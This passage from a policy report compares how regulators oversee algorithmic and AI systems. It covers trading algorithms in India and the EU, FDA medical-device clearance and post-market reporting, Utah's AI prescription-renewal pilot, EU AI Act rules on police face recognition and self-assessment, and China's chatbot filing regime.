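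The records let the SEC reconstruct all of this, but they did not prevent it. India's identifiers would not have raised an alarm either, because if an exchange had approved Knight's router, all 4 million orders could have had valid IDs. A review of the new code might have caught the reused signal, but it could not have caught a mistake in installing the code weeks later. The power to block a single ID would have been more useful, but Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so an official would have had to notice the problem and decide very quickly.

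An automatic limit inside the firm would have worked faster. RTS 6 now requires several, including caps on the size and number of orders. Another limit shuts a strategy down after it has run a set number of times, until a member of staff turns it back on. But in 2022, four years after these rules took effect, European supervisors examined firms' controls and found practices "often divergent and not always robust", according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The notices and trade reports that supervisors received every year had not shown how good the controls were, so they had to ask the firms directly.

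### Machine learning in trading

An Algo ID doesn't show whether an algorithm uses AI, so Indian regulators collect that information separately. A 2019 SEBI circular requires brokers to report the AI and machine-learning systems they offer or use, and BSE reminded them of this in *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems* (2025). SEBI consulted on principles for using such systems in June 2025. In November 2026 its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, promised detailed guidelines soon, which would cover disclosure, firms' accountability and human oversight of critical decisions, according to Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026). Nobody can review each order when a program sends dozens a second, so the effect of human oversight will depend largely on which decisions SEBI considers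 critical.

In guidance for national supervisors in February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, acknowledged that firms now use AI extensively in algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026). Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 deals with AI specifically, as Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* points out, but ESMA expects firms to recognise how AI affects their trading. Firms must stress-test and document material changes to a strategy, and they remain responsible for algorithms they outsource, according to the regulatory news service RegAlert.

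Models that keep learning will make these records harder to use. An investigator can use an identifier to find the model that placed an order in March, but by June that model may behave differently under the same identifier. To find out why it placed the order, the investigator would need a copy of the model from that day, which the firm may not have kept.

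## Medical AI: approval before sale and weak sight of what follows

A medical AI system can change after approval, just as a trading model can. The FDA partly addresses this by approving some future versions together with the first. Once a device is on sale, though, the agency learns little about how accurate it is in any particular hospital. Utah is trying a different kind of licence, under which an AI system began renewing prescriptions in January 2026 and state officials receive monthly figures on its decisions.

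### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices, which include some software, into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, can go on sale without a review. Class II covers moderate risks and includes most AI that reads medical images. Class III is for devices that keep people alive or could seriously harm them, such as pacemakers. The class largely determines the route to market:

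| Route | Used for | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly Class II | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale |
| De Novo request | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | General rules, plus any special ones the FDA sets, can control the risks |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective |

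Most AI devices take the first route, and the older product they are compared with need not use AI. The De Novo route is for devices with no suitable predecessor. IDx-DR took this route and in 2018 became the first authorised AI system to screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Later products can use a De Novo device as their point of comparison.

A company can get clearance without a clinical study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined public records for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. It found a clinical performance study for 505 devices and none for 218, and the information was missing for the other 180. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but hospitals choosing a product have usually seen only what was published.

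The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). None used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA has cautioned that the list is not comprehensive. The list also omits software that the agency doesn't regulate as a device. Since 2016, for example, federal law has exempted some programs that advise doctors, if the doctor can check the basis for the advice.

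### Approving updates in advance

A company normally needs a new clearance before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For AI, each retraining could therefore require another review, which may take months. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* instead, which describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The company then doesn't need to apply again before releasing an update that fits the plan and passes the tests.

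Suppose a company has a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans of adults. Its plan allows the company to retrain the program on images from new scanner models. Each new version must detect at least 92% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans and correctly clear at least 90% of the scans without one. The company adds 20,000 images from a new scanner, and the updated program scores 94% and 91%. The plan covers this update, so hospitals can have it straight away. Next, the company trains the program to find blood clots as well. The plan doesn't cover this new diagnosis, so the company must apply again however well the program does.

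This is more precise than the rules in California, which don't list software updates, or in India, where every change to an approved trading algorithm needs fresh approval. But the FDA may not know which version a hospital is running. The company keeps the test records, and the agency may see them only if it asks or inspects. The agency can require a company to report when a device doesn't work as the plan intended, but someone has to notice the problem first. A fixed set of test scans won't reveal that the program does badly on a new hospital's patients.

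### What the reports after sale leave out

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries linked to it, and any malfunction that would probably cause either if it happened again. The deadline is usually 30 days, but it is five working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions.

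Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined how much the FDA learns from adverse-event reports. They linked records of AI devices with 510(k) clearance to the agency's database of these reports. Their dataset had 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, an average of just over one report per device. Nearly two-thirds of the reports concerned two products, a machine that identifies microbes and an app-based blood-glucose monitor.

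All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Without a location, the FDA can't tell whether a device is failing in one hospital or many. The event categories could also mislead, since companies had classified two events as deaths, but neither report identified the device as the cause.

The number of reports also doesn't show how dangerous a device is. The glucose monitor had 275 reports, many of them about users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A system that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely had only two, both about it failing to send emergency alerts. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

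The most serious gap concerns errors that are visible only across many patients. Suppose a program detects 90% of tumours in the hospitals that tested it but only 75% in a new hospital with different scanners and patients. If 200 of the new hospital's patients have a tumour each year, the program will miss 50 of them instead of 20. A doctor who discovers one of these misses has little reason to report it, because even a program that works as advertised misses some tumours. The hospital would have to compare the program's results with the final diagnoses of all its patients to find the problem. Babic and colleagues point out that the reporting system does not provide for this sort of decline, which involves no malfunction in the ordinary sense. Doctors who find a tool unhelpful may also stop looking at its results.

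They suggest that companies file a quarterly update if they have significantly changed a device's training data or the conditions in which it is used. This would help with changes the company knows about. Measuring accuracy in each hospital would also require hospitals to share their patients' diagnoses, which is a much larger demand.

Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. Hardware may explain part of this difference, which would weaken the case it makes for demanding more evidence before sale. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment, against 2.1% of software-only products. After adjusting for such factors, the researchers estimated the one-year recall risk for a typical radiology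 device at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

In the same study, the researchers found no matching report in the FDA's adverse-event database for 29 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by company and product name, so they may have missed some reports. Even so, the reports probably gave no warning of many of these recalls.

### Utah's prescription agreement

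States license doctors and pharmacists, and Utah has used that authority to let software do part of a doctor's job. The software comes from Doctronic, which offers medical advice through a chatbot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) grants the permission, and despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The agreement is in substance a licence, since the state promises not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the conditions. Utah calls it "regulatory mitigation" and says it isn't an approval. The initial term was 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, and the state can cancel the agreement at any time.

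The system may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The agreement covered 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The drugs include blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or prescription label. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is working. It approves the renewal if everything fits its guidelines and otherwise passes the case to a doctor. The service costs $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

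Under the agreement, doctors check less as the trial goes on. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

These numbers are enough to find common mistakes but not rare ones. Suppose the system makes a dangerous decision once in every 1,000 renewals, each patient has one renewal, and the reviewing doctor always spots the mistake. The chance of finding at least one in the first 250 cases is 1 − 0.999^250, or about 22%. Over the first 1,250 it rises to 71%. If doctors then check 50 renewals a month, their chance of finding one is about 5% each month.

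Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals its system accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctors agreed with the system. The report must also include complaints and a random sample of cases with names removed. Doctronic must log every decision and report any harm to a patient it learns of. Patients get contact details for complaining directly to the state, so officials don't depend entirely on the company for information. The FDA's adverse-event database has no count comparable to the number of renewals.

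### Early results and doctors' objections

About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely. The office had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

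In May, the state published figures for the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one doctor accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. That leaves about two renewals in every 100 requests that neither doctor accepted. The system erred towards caution, as doctors thought it could have recommended renewal in 31% of the cases it passed to them.

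The 97% figure is generous, because it required a favourable judgement from only one of two doctors. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its system had collected. If the system failed to ask about a kidney problem, the doctor might not have known about it either. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, which would reduce this risk. Utah has since strengthened its records requirements, removed one drug from the list and begun an independent check of the data, according to slides from the state.

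On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the trial. The board said it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that the trial was already safe because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. A doctor did review every renewal at that stage, but this didn't address the worry about later phases, when the review would come after the patient had the prescription.

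At a June meeting, one board member complained that the discussion had started with how to do this rather than whether to (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Another raised liability. The Center for Data Innovation, which supports the trial, argues that the agreement helps with this by settling in advance who is responsible. Continuity of care is also a practical problem, because the doctor who first prescribed a drug may not learn that Doctronic has renewed it (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to push for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. The board and the AI office have since formed a joint working group.

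### Licensing a use instead of a product

The FDA authorises a product for a stated purpose, and the company can then sell it to hospitals across the country. Utah licensed one company to perform one task for its residents, so it can follow the system's decisions and calculate how often doctors disagree with them. But officials have to negotiate the terms for each use. For example, Utah set new review stages of 100 and 500 patients when it allowed Nolla Health to issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A small state office can probably manage a handful of these agreements, but not one for every use of the 1,614 products on the FDA's list.

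The two kinds of licence can also apply to the same software. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. If Nolla's system is a medical device, it may need the FDA's permission too. The same question arises for Doctronic, whose agreement leaves federal law in force. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that in July the FDA had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic trial. Unless that changes, Utah's review will have to substitute for a federal one.

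### Licensing software like a doctor

Utah's phases resemble a doctor's training, in which supervision loosens with experience. Some health-policy researchers would go further and license clinical AI much as states license doctors. A system would have to pass an examination and complete supervised practice before working alone within a defined scope. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved or cleared it.

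Licensing is most attractive for general medical chatbots, because a company can't run a clinical study for every question patients might ask. Medical boards can't test doctors on every case either, so they test general competence and investigate complaints later.

But a board can learn something lasting about a doctor from an examination because a doctor's knowledge and habits change slowly, whereas a company can replace an AI model overnight and keep the same product name. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since reviewers had found it too cautious. Regular updates are expected under the agreement, but doctors don't have to resume reviewing every case after one, so Doctronic could earn lighter supervision with one version and keep it after switching to another.

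Software can also be copied, so a dangerous flaw in it could affect every patient who uses it, whereas a doctor's blind spot harms only that doctor's patients. But a regulator can run thousands of test cases on an exact copy of the software, which would be impractical with a doctor, and one correction can fix every copy. A practitioner's licence for AI would therefore have to name a particular version and specify which updates need new tests, much as an FDA change control plan does.

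## The European Union: permission for police face recognition, registration for most other high-risk uses

The European Union licenses one use of AI even more narrowly than Utah does. Under the EU's AI Act, police need permission each time they want to run live face recognition in a public place. For most other high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or score borrowers, the developer checks its own system and enters it in a database, without needing anyone's permission. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages, and in July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems.

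### The ban and its exceptions

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the Act's ban on police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in places open to the public. The ban mostly concerns cameras that compare passers-by with a watch list while those people are still nearby.

The ban has three exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for a suspect in certain serious crimes, if the maximum sentence in the country concerned is at least four years.

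Each country chooses whether to use these exceptions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A country that uses them must specify in national law which purposes and crimes they cover, so it could permit searches for missing children but not for suspects. A country could also extend the ban to private companies, according to *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide by the digital rights campaigners EDRi.

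Some lawyers think the exceptions are too loose. Article 5 lets police use the technology to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", and a post on the legal website Verfassungsblog argues that this could include people who aren't formally suspected of anything. How loose the exceptions are in practice will therefore depend largely on how closely judges question each request.

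### One search, step by step

Suppose a nine-year-old girl disappears near a railway station on a Friday evening, and the police have evidence that someone abducted her. Their country allows live face recognition in searches for abduction victims, and the police want to use it on the station's cameras to find her.

Before using the system, the police must have assessed its impact on fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database. A well-prepared force would do both long before an emergency. In an emergency, a force that hasn't registered the system can start the search first, as long as it then registers without undue delay. Article 5 has no similar exception for the impact assessment.

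Next, the police need authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. They must explain why the search is necessary and proportionate, and the judge must limit how long it lasts, where it takes place and whom it targets. The judge might allow twelve hours at this station and the next one, with only the girl's photograph on the watch list. If the police also want to look for the man last seen with her, they must show that the exception for suspects covers him.

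Because the girl is in danger, the police can start immediately and request authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge's decision, so a search could run for more than a day before anyone outside the police approves it.

The police can't rely on a match alone to make a decision with adverse legal effects for someone. They must also report the search to the national data protection authority and the *market surveillance authority*, which enforces the AI Act. Both authorities send annual reports to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which publishes combined figures.

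### What the authorities learn from a search

The judge receives a detailed request, but the notice to the two authorities can contain much less. It must include at least the information required for the annual reports, for which Article 5 specifies only the number of decisions on requests for authorisation and their results. The notice must leave out "sensitive operational data".

If 100,000 people passed the cameras during the search and the system wrongly flagged one in every 10,000, it would produce about ten false matches. Article 5 doesn't explicitly require the police to report them, although national law could. Utah's officials get better information about errors in prescription renewals, because Doctronic has to report how often doctors disagree with its system.

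Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* describes lighter duties for police who search recorded footage. To look for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime. They must record each use in the police file, which the authorities can ask to see, and submit annual reports that may combine several uses. A force that recorded footage from the station's cameras and searched it the next morning would therefore not have to send a separate notice.

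### Which countries use the exception

There seems to be no public count of the countries that have allowed live face recognition or of the searches they have run. Countries must send the Commission their rules within 30 days of adopting them, so it should know which ones allow live face recognition. The Commission's annual reports should eventually show how many requests judges approved.

The ban has applied since February 2025, but the authorities could not enforce it under the Act until August 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found in May that countries were still choosing these authorities and had little practical experience with the bans.

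In Italy, for example, the investigative outlet IrpiMedia revealed in 2023 that the authorities were using face recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium. The interior minister told the Senate in March 2025 that the system followed privacy law. A little over two months later, the data protection authority objected and the ministry suspended the system. Journalists had found it about two years before the regulator acted. The Act's duty to notify the authorities should help in such cases, but only if the police comply with it.

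In 2026 the Italian government drafted a decree to bring national law into line with the Act. The draft repeated the Act's exceptions, but some provisions raised doubts about their compliance with EU law, according to Eunews (2026). On 4 August the government approved a version that requires checks by a prosecutor and a judge, bans permanent biometric archives and requires images to be deleted after seven days (il Giornale, *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale*, 2026). Italy had switched on live face recognition by 1 October, according to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026).

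Other governments have moved towards using the technology. In July 2026 a German parliamentary committee approved a bill that would let the federal police use AI for real-time surveillance, according to The Munich Eye's *German Federal Police Granted Expanded Surveillance Powers with New Legislation*. Hungary passed a law allowing face recognition at Pride events. Legal experts think the AI Act prohibits this, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*.

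### Self-assessment for most other systems

The Act lists eight areas in which AI systems may be high-risk, including education, employment, essential services such as credit, and policing. AI used in regulated products such as medical devices forms another group. In the eight areas, the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", first decides whether its system is high-risk.

A system in one of these areas can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 6 AI Act* includes the example of software that sorts incoming documents into categories. A system that profiles people can't be exempt. A developer that claims an exemption must write down its reasons, register the system and show the authority its assessment on request.

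The July 2026 amendments made this registration less informative. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the form no longer includes a summary of the developer's reasons for claiming an exemption or the list of countries where the system is available. An official can still see which exemption the developer claimed, but must ask for the reasons.

The developer of a high-risk system carries out a *conformity assessment*. For a program that ranks job applicants, the developer checks its data, accuracy, documentation and provisions for human oversight against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the program complies. Of the systems in the eight listed areas, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor. Products such as medical devices follow the procedures in their own laws, which often involve an outside assessor.

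The developer must then register the system in the EU database. Public bodies that use a high-risk system must register too, and they can't use one that is missing from the database. Private deployers may register voluntarily, according to Future of Life Institute's *Recital 131*. The public may therefore learn which city councils use a program to assess benefit claims, but not which employers use one to rank job applicants.

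Some of the resulting information reaches the authority automatically, but it has to ask for much of the detail:

| Information | Who produces it | How the authority gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | Developer, and any public body using the system | Automatically |
| Impact assessment on fundamental rights | Public bodies and some private deployers, such as lenders | Automatically |
| Serious incident report | Developer, after a warning from the deployer if necessary | Automatically |
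| Notice that a system may be dangerous | Deployer | Automatically |
| Conformity assessment and technical file | Developer | On request |
| Reasons for claiming an exemption | Developer | On request |
| Data from monitoring after sale | Developer | On request |
| Activity logs | Deployer, if it controls them | On request |

Police, migration, asylum and border systems are registered in a section of the database that is closed to the public. Only the Commission and the national market surveillance authorities can see it, and each authority can see only its own country's part. If French and Italian police used the same faulty software, neither country's authority could discover this from the database alone. AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks, is registered only at national level.

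### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

Deployers must keep activity logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short to investigate discrimination. Suppose a program ranks a woman near the bottom of a list of applicants on 10 January. In August an equality body notices that the employer has hired very few women. It can request documents through the market surveillance authority, but the employer may already have lawfully deleted the January logs.

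The developer must also monitor the system after sale and write a plan for collecting and analysing information about its performance, but it sends this information to the authority only on request. The Commission was originally supposed to prescribe a common template for these plans. The 2026 amendments replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Developers will have more freedom to design plans that suit their systems, but officials may find it harder to compare the results.

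The developer must report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the developer and then the authority. The deployer must also stop using the system if it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions.

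Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so in principle the Act covers discrimination as well as injuries. But a company can report discrimination only if it notices the pattern. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, so those people have a reason to ask questions or complain, but a rejected applicant still won't know how the program ranked everyone else.

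Some reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most general AI models. It generally receives them when the same company developed both the model and the high-risk system built on it. The office must then pass the relevant information to the national authority.

### The new timetable

These duties were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

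| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on live face recognition by police, with its exceptions |
| 2 August 2026 | National authorities' enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the eight listed areas |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

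Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that authorities cannot enforce the Act until their governments have set them up. The six-month logging duty and the rules on searching recorded footage will both apply from December 2027.

The postponement covers the definition of a high-risk system and the main duties of developers and deployers. It doesn't include the articles on registration or incident reports, but those are probably of little use until the definition applies. Article 5 lets police use live face recognition only if they do an impact assessment under Article 27, which lawmakers have postponed. Police should probably do the assessment anyway, because the requirement is also in Article 5.

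Many older systems may never enter the database. A developer that sells its first copy of a hiring program on 1 December 2027 can keep selling that program to private employers without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Developers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major changes afterwards. A regulator that relied on the database would know more about new hiring programs than about the older ones that employers already use.

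### What compliance costs

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a developer €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system. Checking compliance would cost another €3,000–7,500. Together, these expenses would add 5–9% to the cost of a system, which the Commission assumed to be about €170,000. Deployers would also spend €5,000–8,000 a year on human oversight, where the system needed it.

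These figures didn't include the cost of creating a quality management system, the internal procedures a developer needs in order to show that it follows the rules. A supporting study for the Commission estimated that cost at €193,000–330,000 for a company starting from nothing, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain the system. A company that already has such procedures, as many makers of medical devices do, would pay much less.

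The Center for Data Innovation used the Commission's study to argue that a small company could pay up to €400,000 to offer one high-risk system. It estimated the total cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, which worked on the study, replied that these estimates did not account for how few AI systems would be high-risk and how much of the required work companies already did.

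Both sides were estimating costs before the technical standards existed. In the 2026 amendments, EU lawmakers acknowledged that delays in preparing the standards and setting up national authorities had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". Small and medium-sized companies could already submit simpler technical documentation, and the amendments extended this option to somewhat larger ones. The simpler documentation should lower their costs but may give officials less to examine.

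### The case for and against self-assessment

The main argument for self-assessment is that there are too many systems for officials to review. In 2021 the Commission expected each country to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to supervise the Act. If a proper review took 20 days, 25 officials who each worked 220 days a year and did nothing else could review 275 systems. The FDA's list of AI medical devices alone has 1,614 entries. With self-assessment, the officials can concentrate on the systems that worry them most.

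Self-assessment is also faster, because a developer can release a system or an important update as soon as it has finished its own checks, without waiting for an official. The EU's delays strengthen this argument, since some companies might have had no authority to apply to if the Act had required licences from August 2026. But because the EU relied on self-assessment and then postponed the duties, companies can keep using high-risk systems without meeting them until they take effect.

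Self-assessment is weak because the developer decides whether its system is high-risk and whether it complies, and has a financial interest in both answers. Malgieri and Pasquale would instead make the developer justify a high-risk system to an authority first. A database entry won't necessarily reveal a poor assessment, since a careless developer can still fill in the form properly. The EU's trading firms approve their own algorithms, and supervisors found uneven controls at these firms, which suggests that self-assessment is a problem in practice.

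Authorities could reduce this problem by requesting some files at random. If an authority examined 5% of registered hiring programs each year, each program would have about a 23% chance of being selected at least once in five years. That would require far fewer staff than licensing every program, and it would give developers a reason to do the assessment properly. But it would miss programs that developers had failed to register.

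## China: filing that works as approval for public chatbots

In China, a company can't lawfully offer a chatbot to the public until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has accepted its filing (*bei'an*). The filing therefore works as an approval, unlike an entry in the EU's database. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed this process, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026).

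### Two filings

The older filing requirement dates from March 2022 and covers algorithms that recommend, rank, search or generate content, or make scheduling decisions such as assigning deliveries. Companies must file only if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, according to a survey of Chinese AI rules (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). The rules don't define those criteria. In practice, the criteria cover all AI services open to the public, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

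The second filing comes from measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. It covers the model behind a service, including its training data and safety tests, while the first focuses on how the service affects its users. A public chatbot may need both filings.

Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm (Xie and Zhao, 2023). This is formally less than an approval requirement, but regulators use filing as a licence. They consult the company repeatedly and test its model before accepting the filing, and they can order an unfiled service offline. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for these consultations and tests, so the practice seems to go beyond what the law provides for.

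In July 2026 the CAC proposed new general rules that would require anyone running an internet service to first get approval from the telecoms regulator (CCTV News, 2026). The rules would give part of the system a firmer legal basis, but they would license the operator rather than the model.

The 2023 measures apply to services for the public in mainland China but not to internal research and use, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out. A bank that scores borrowers with its own generative model therefore needs no filing if only its staff use it, even though the scores affect thousands of customers. The EU's list of high-risk uses would cover this use. Anyone can download Chinese open-weight models, and the measures don't cover them when people run them abroad.

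### One chatbot's route to a number

Suppose a Beijing company wants to launch a chatbot it has trained. It first tests the chatbot against a national standard that took effect in November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard presents its test methods as a reference, but in practice it is the benchmark for filing.

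The company compiles a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and updates it every week. It also writes at least 2,000 questions that might draw out harmful content, 500 that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The main tests are as follows:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items each of text, images and so on | 96% acceptable |
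| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, so the company can't meet it by filtering out bad answers. A chatbot that refuses every sensitive question would pass the first refusal test but fail the second.

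The company then applies to the CAC's Beijing office. Besides the self-assessment, its file includes the keyword list, the test questions, the instructions it gave the people who labelled its data, and the identity of the employee responsible for the algorithm. The local office runs its own tests and may ask for changes. Once the national office completes the filing, the CAC publishes the service's number, which the company must display in the app with the model's name. Beijing had 325 filed services by 28 October 2026 (Beijing Daily, 2026), about a quarter of the national total.

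Outsiders can't tell how strict the officials are. Pi and colleagues could not establish how officials check the files, or whether there are enough staff to do it. The CAC announces the number of completed filings, but not the number of applications or refusals, or the waiting times. Companies therefore can't use the announcements to estimate how long to allow before a launch, and researchers can't use them to calculate how often the CAC rejects applications.

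### Applications built on a filed model

A travel agency that adds a chatbot to its app by calling another company's filed model has a lighter duty. It registers the application with the local office, which records who runs it and which model it uses but doesn't conduct a full review. The developer's filing doesn't exempt the agency from registering. *Has Your Company Filed Its AI?* (Zhu and Lü, 2026) describes a company that unsuccessfully argued during an inspection that it was exempt for this reason.

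An agency doesn't normally need a full filing if it only writes prompts for the model or connects the model to its own documents, but it might if it retrains the model. Zhu and Lü say that no public rule sets how much retraining requires a full filing. AppInChina, a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market, takes the stricter view in its guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that any fine-tuned model needs its own filing. Companies in borderline cases have a reason to describe their changes as minor.

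Registration records which model each application uses, so if CAC officials find a fault in one model, they can look up the registered applications that depend on it. Indian officials can trace a trading algorithm across several brokers in much the same way. American and European regulators have no comparable record for chatbots.

### What the CAC learns after filing

Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days. Yet in September and October 2026, the CAC announced a change to only one of more than 1,200 services. Developers surely updated far more models in that time. Perhaps most updates don't change the filed information, or the CAC doesn't publish every change, but there is little sign in the public record that the CAC tracks models from version to version. The national standard requires only an in-house safety assessment after an important update.

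An old entry in the algorithm register may reveal little about a company's newer models. DeepSeek first appeared in the register in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous, and still had only two entries in November 2025. The regulator knew about the company early on, but the first entry could hardly have described what the later model could do.

Companies must provide a channel for receiving complaints and set deadlines for handling them. The CAC can also inspect services, a power carried over from the earlier algorithm rules, according to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance* (2024). Companies also keep logs for the authorities. Models that run on a phone must store safety logs that the company can retrieve later, which matters because the conversation may never reach its servers. In September 2026, the CAC announced three phone-based services,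 including YOYO Claw.

Some of these records are about people, because a chatbot's log includes what its users wanted to know, while a driverless car's activity log mostly describes the machine. The national standard also requires a service to check what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy information". The regulator that oversees these services also censors the internet.

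### Companion chatbots and phone agents

Newer rules require more information once a service is running. Since 15 July 2026, special measures have covered chatbots that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in China*). Their providers must assess safety and report to the provincial office before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Latham & Watkins). They must submit another report when new technology causes a major change to the service (Han Kun, 2026). The provincial office shares the reports with other departments (City-Yuwa translation, 2026).

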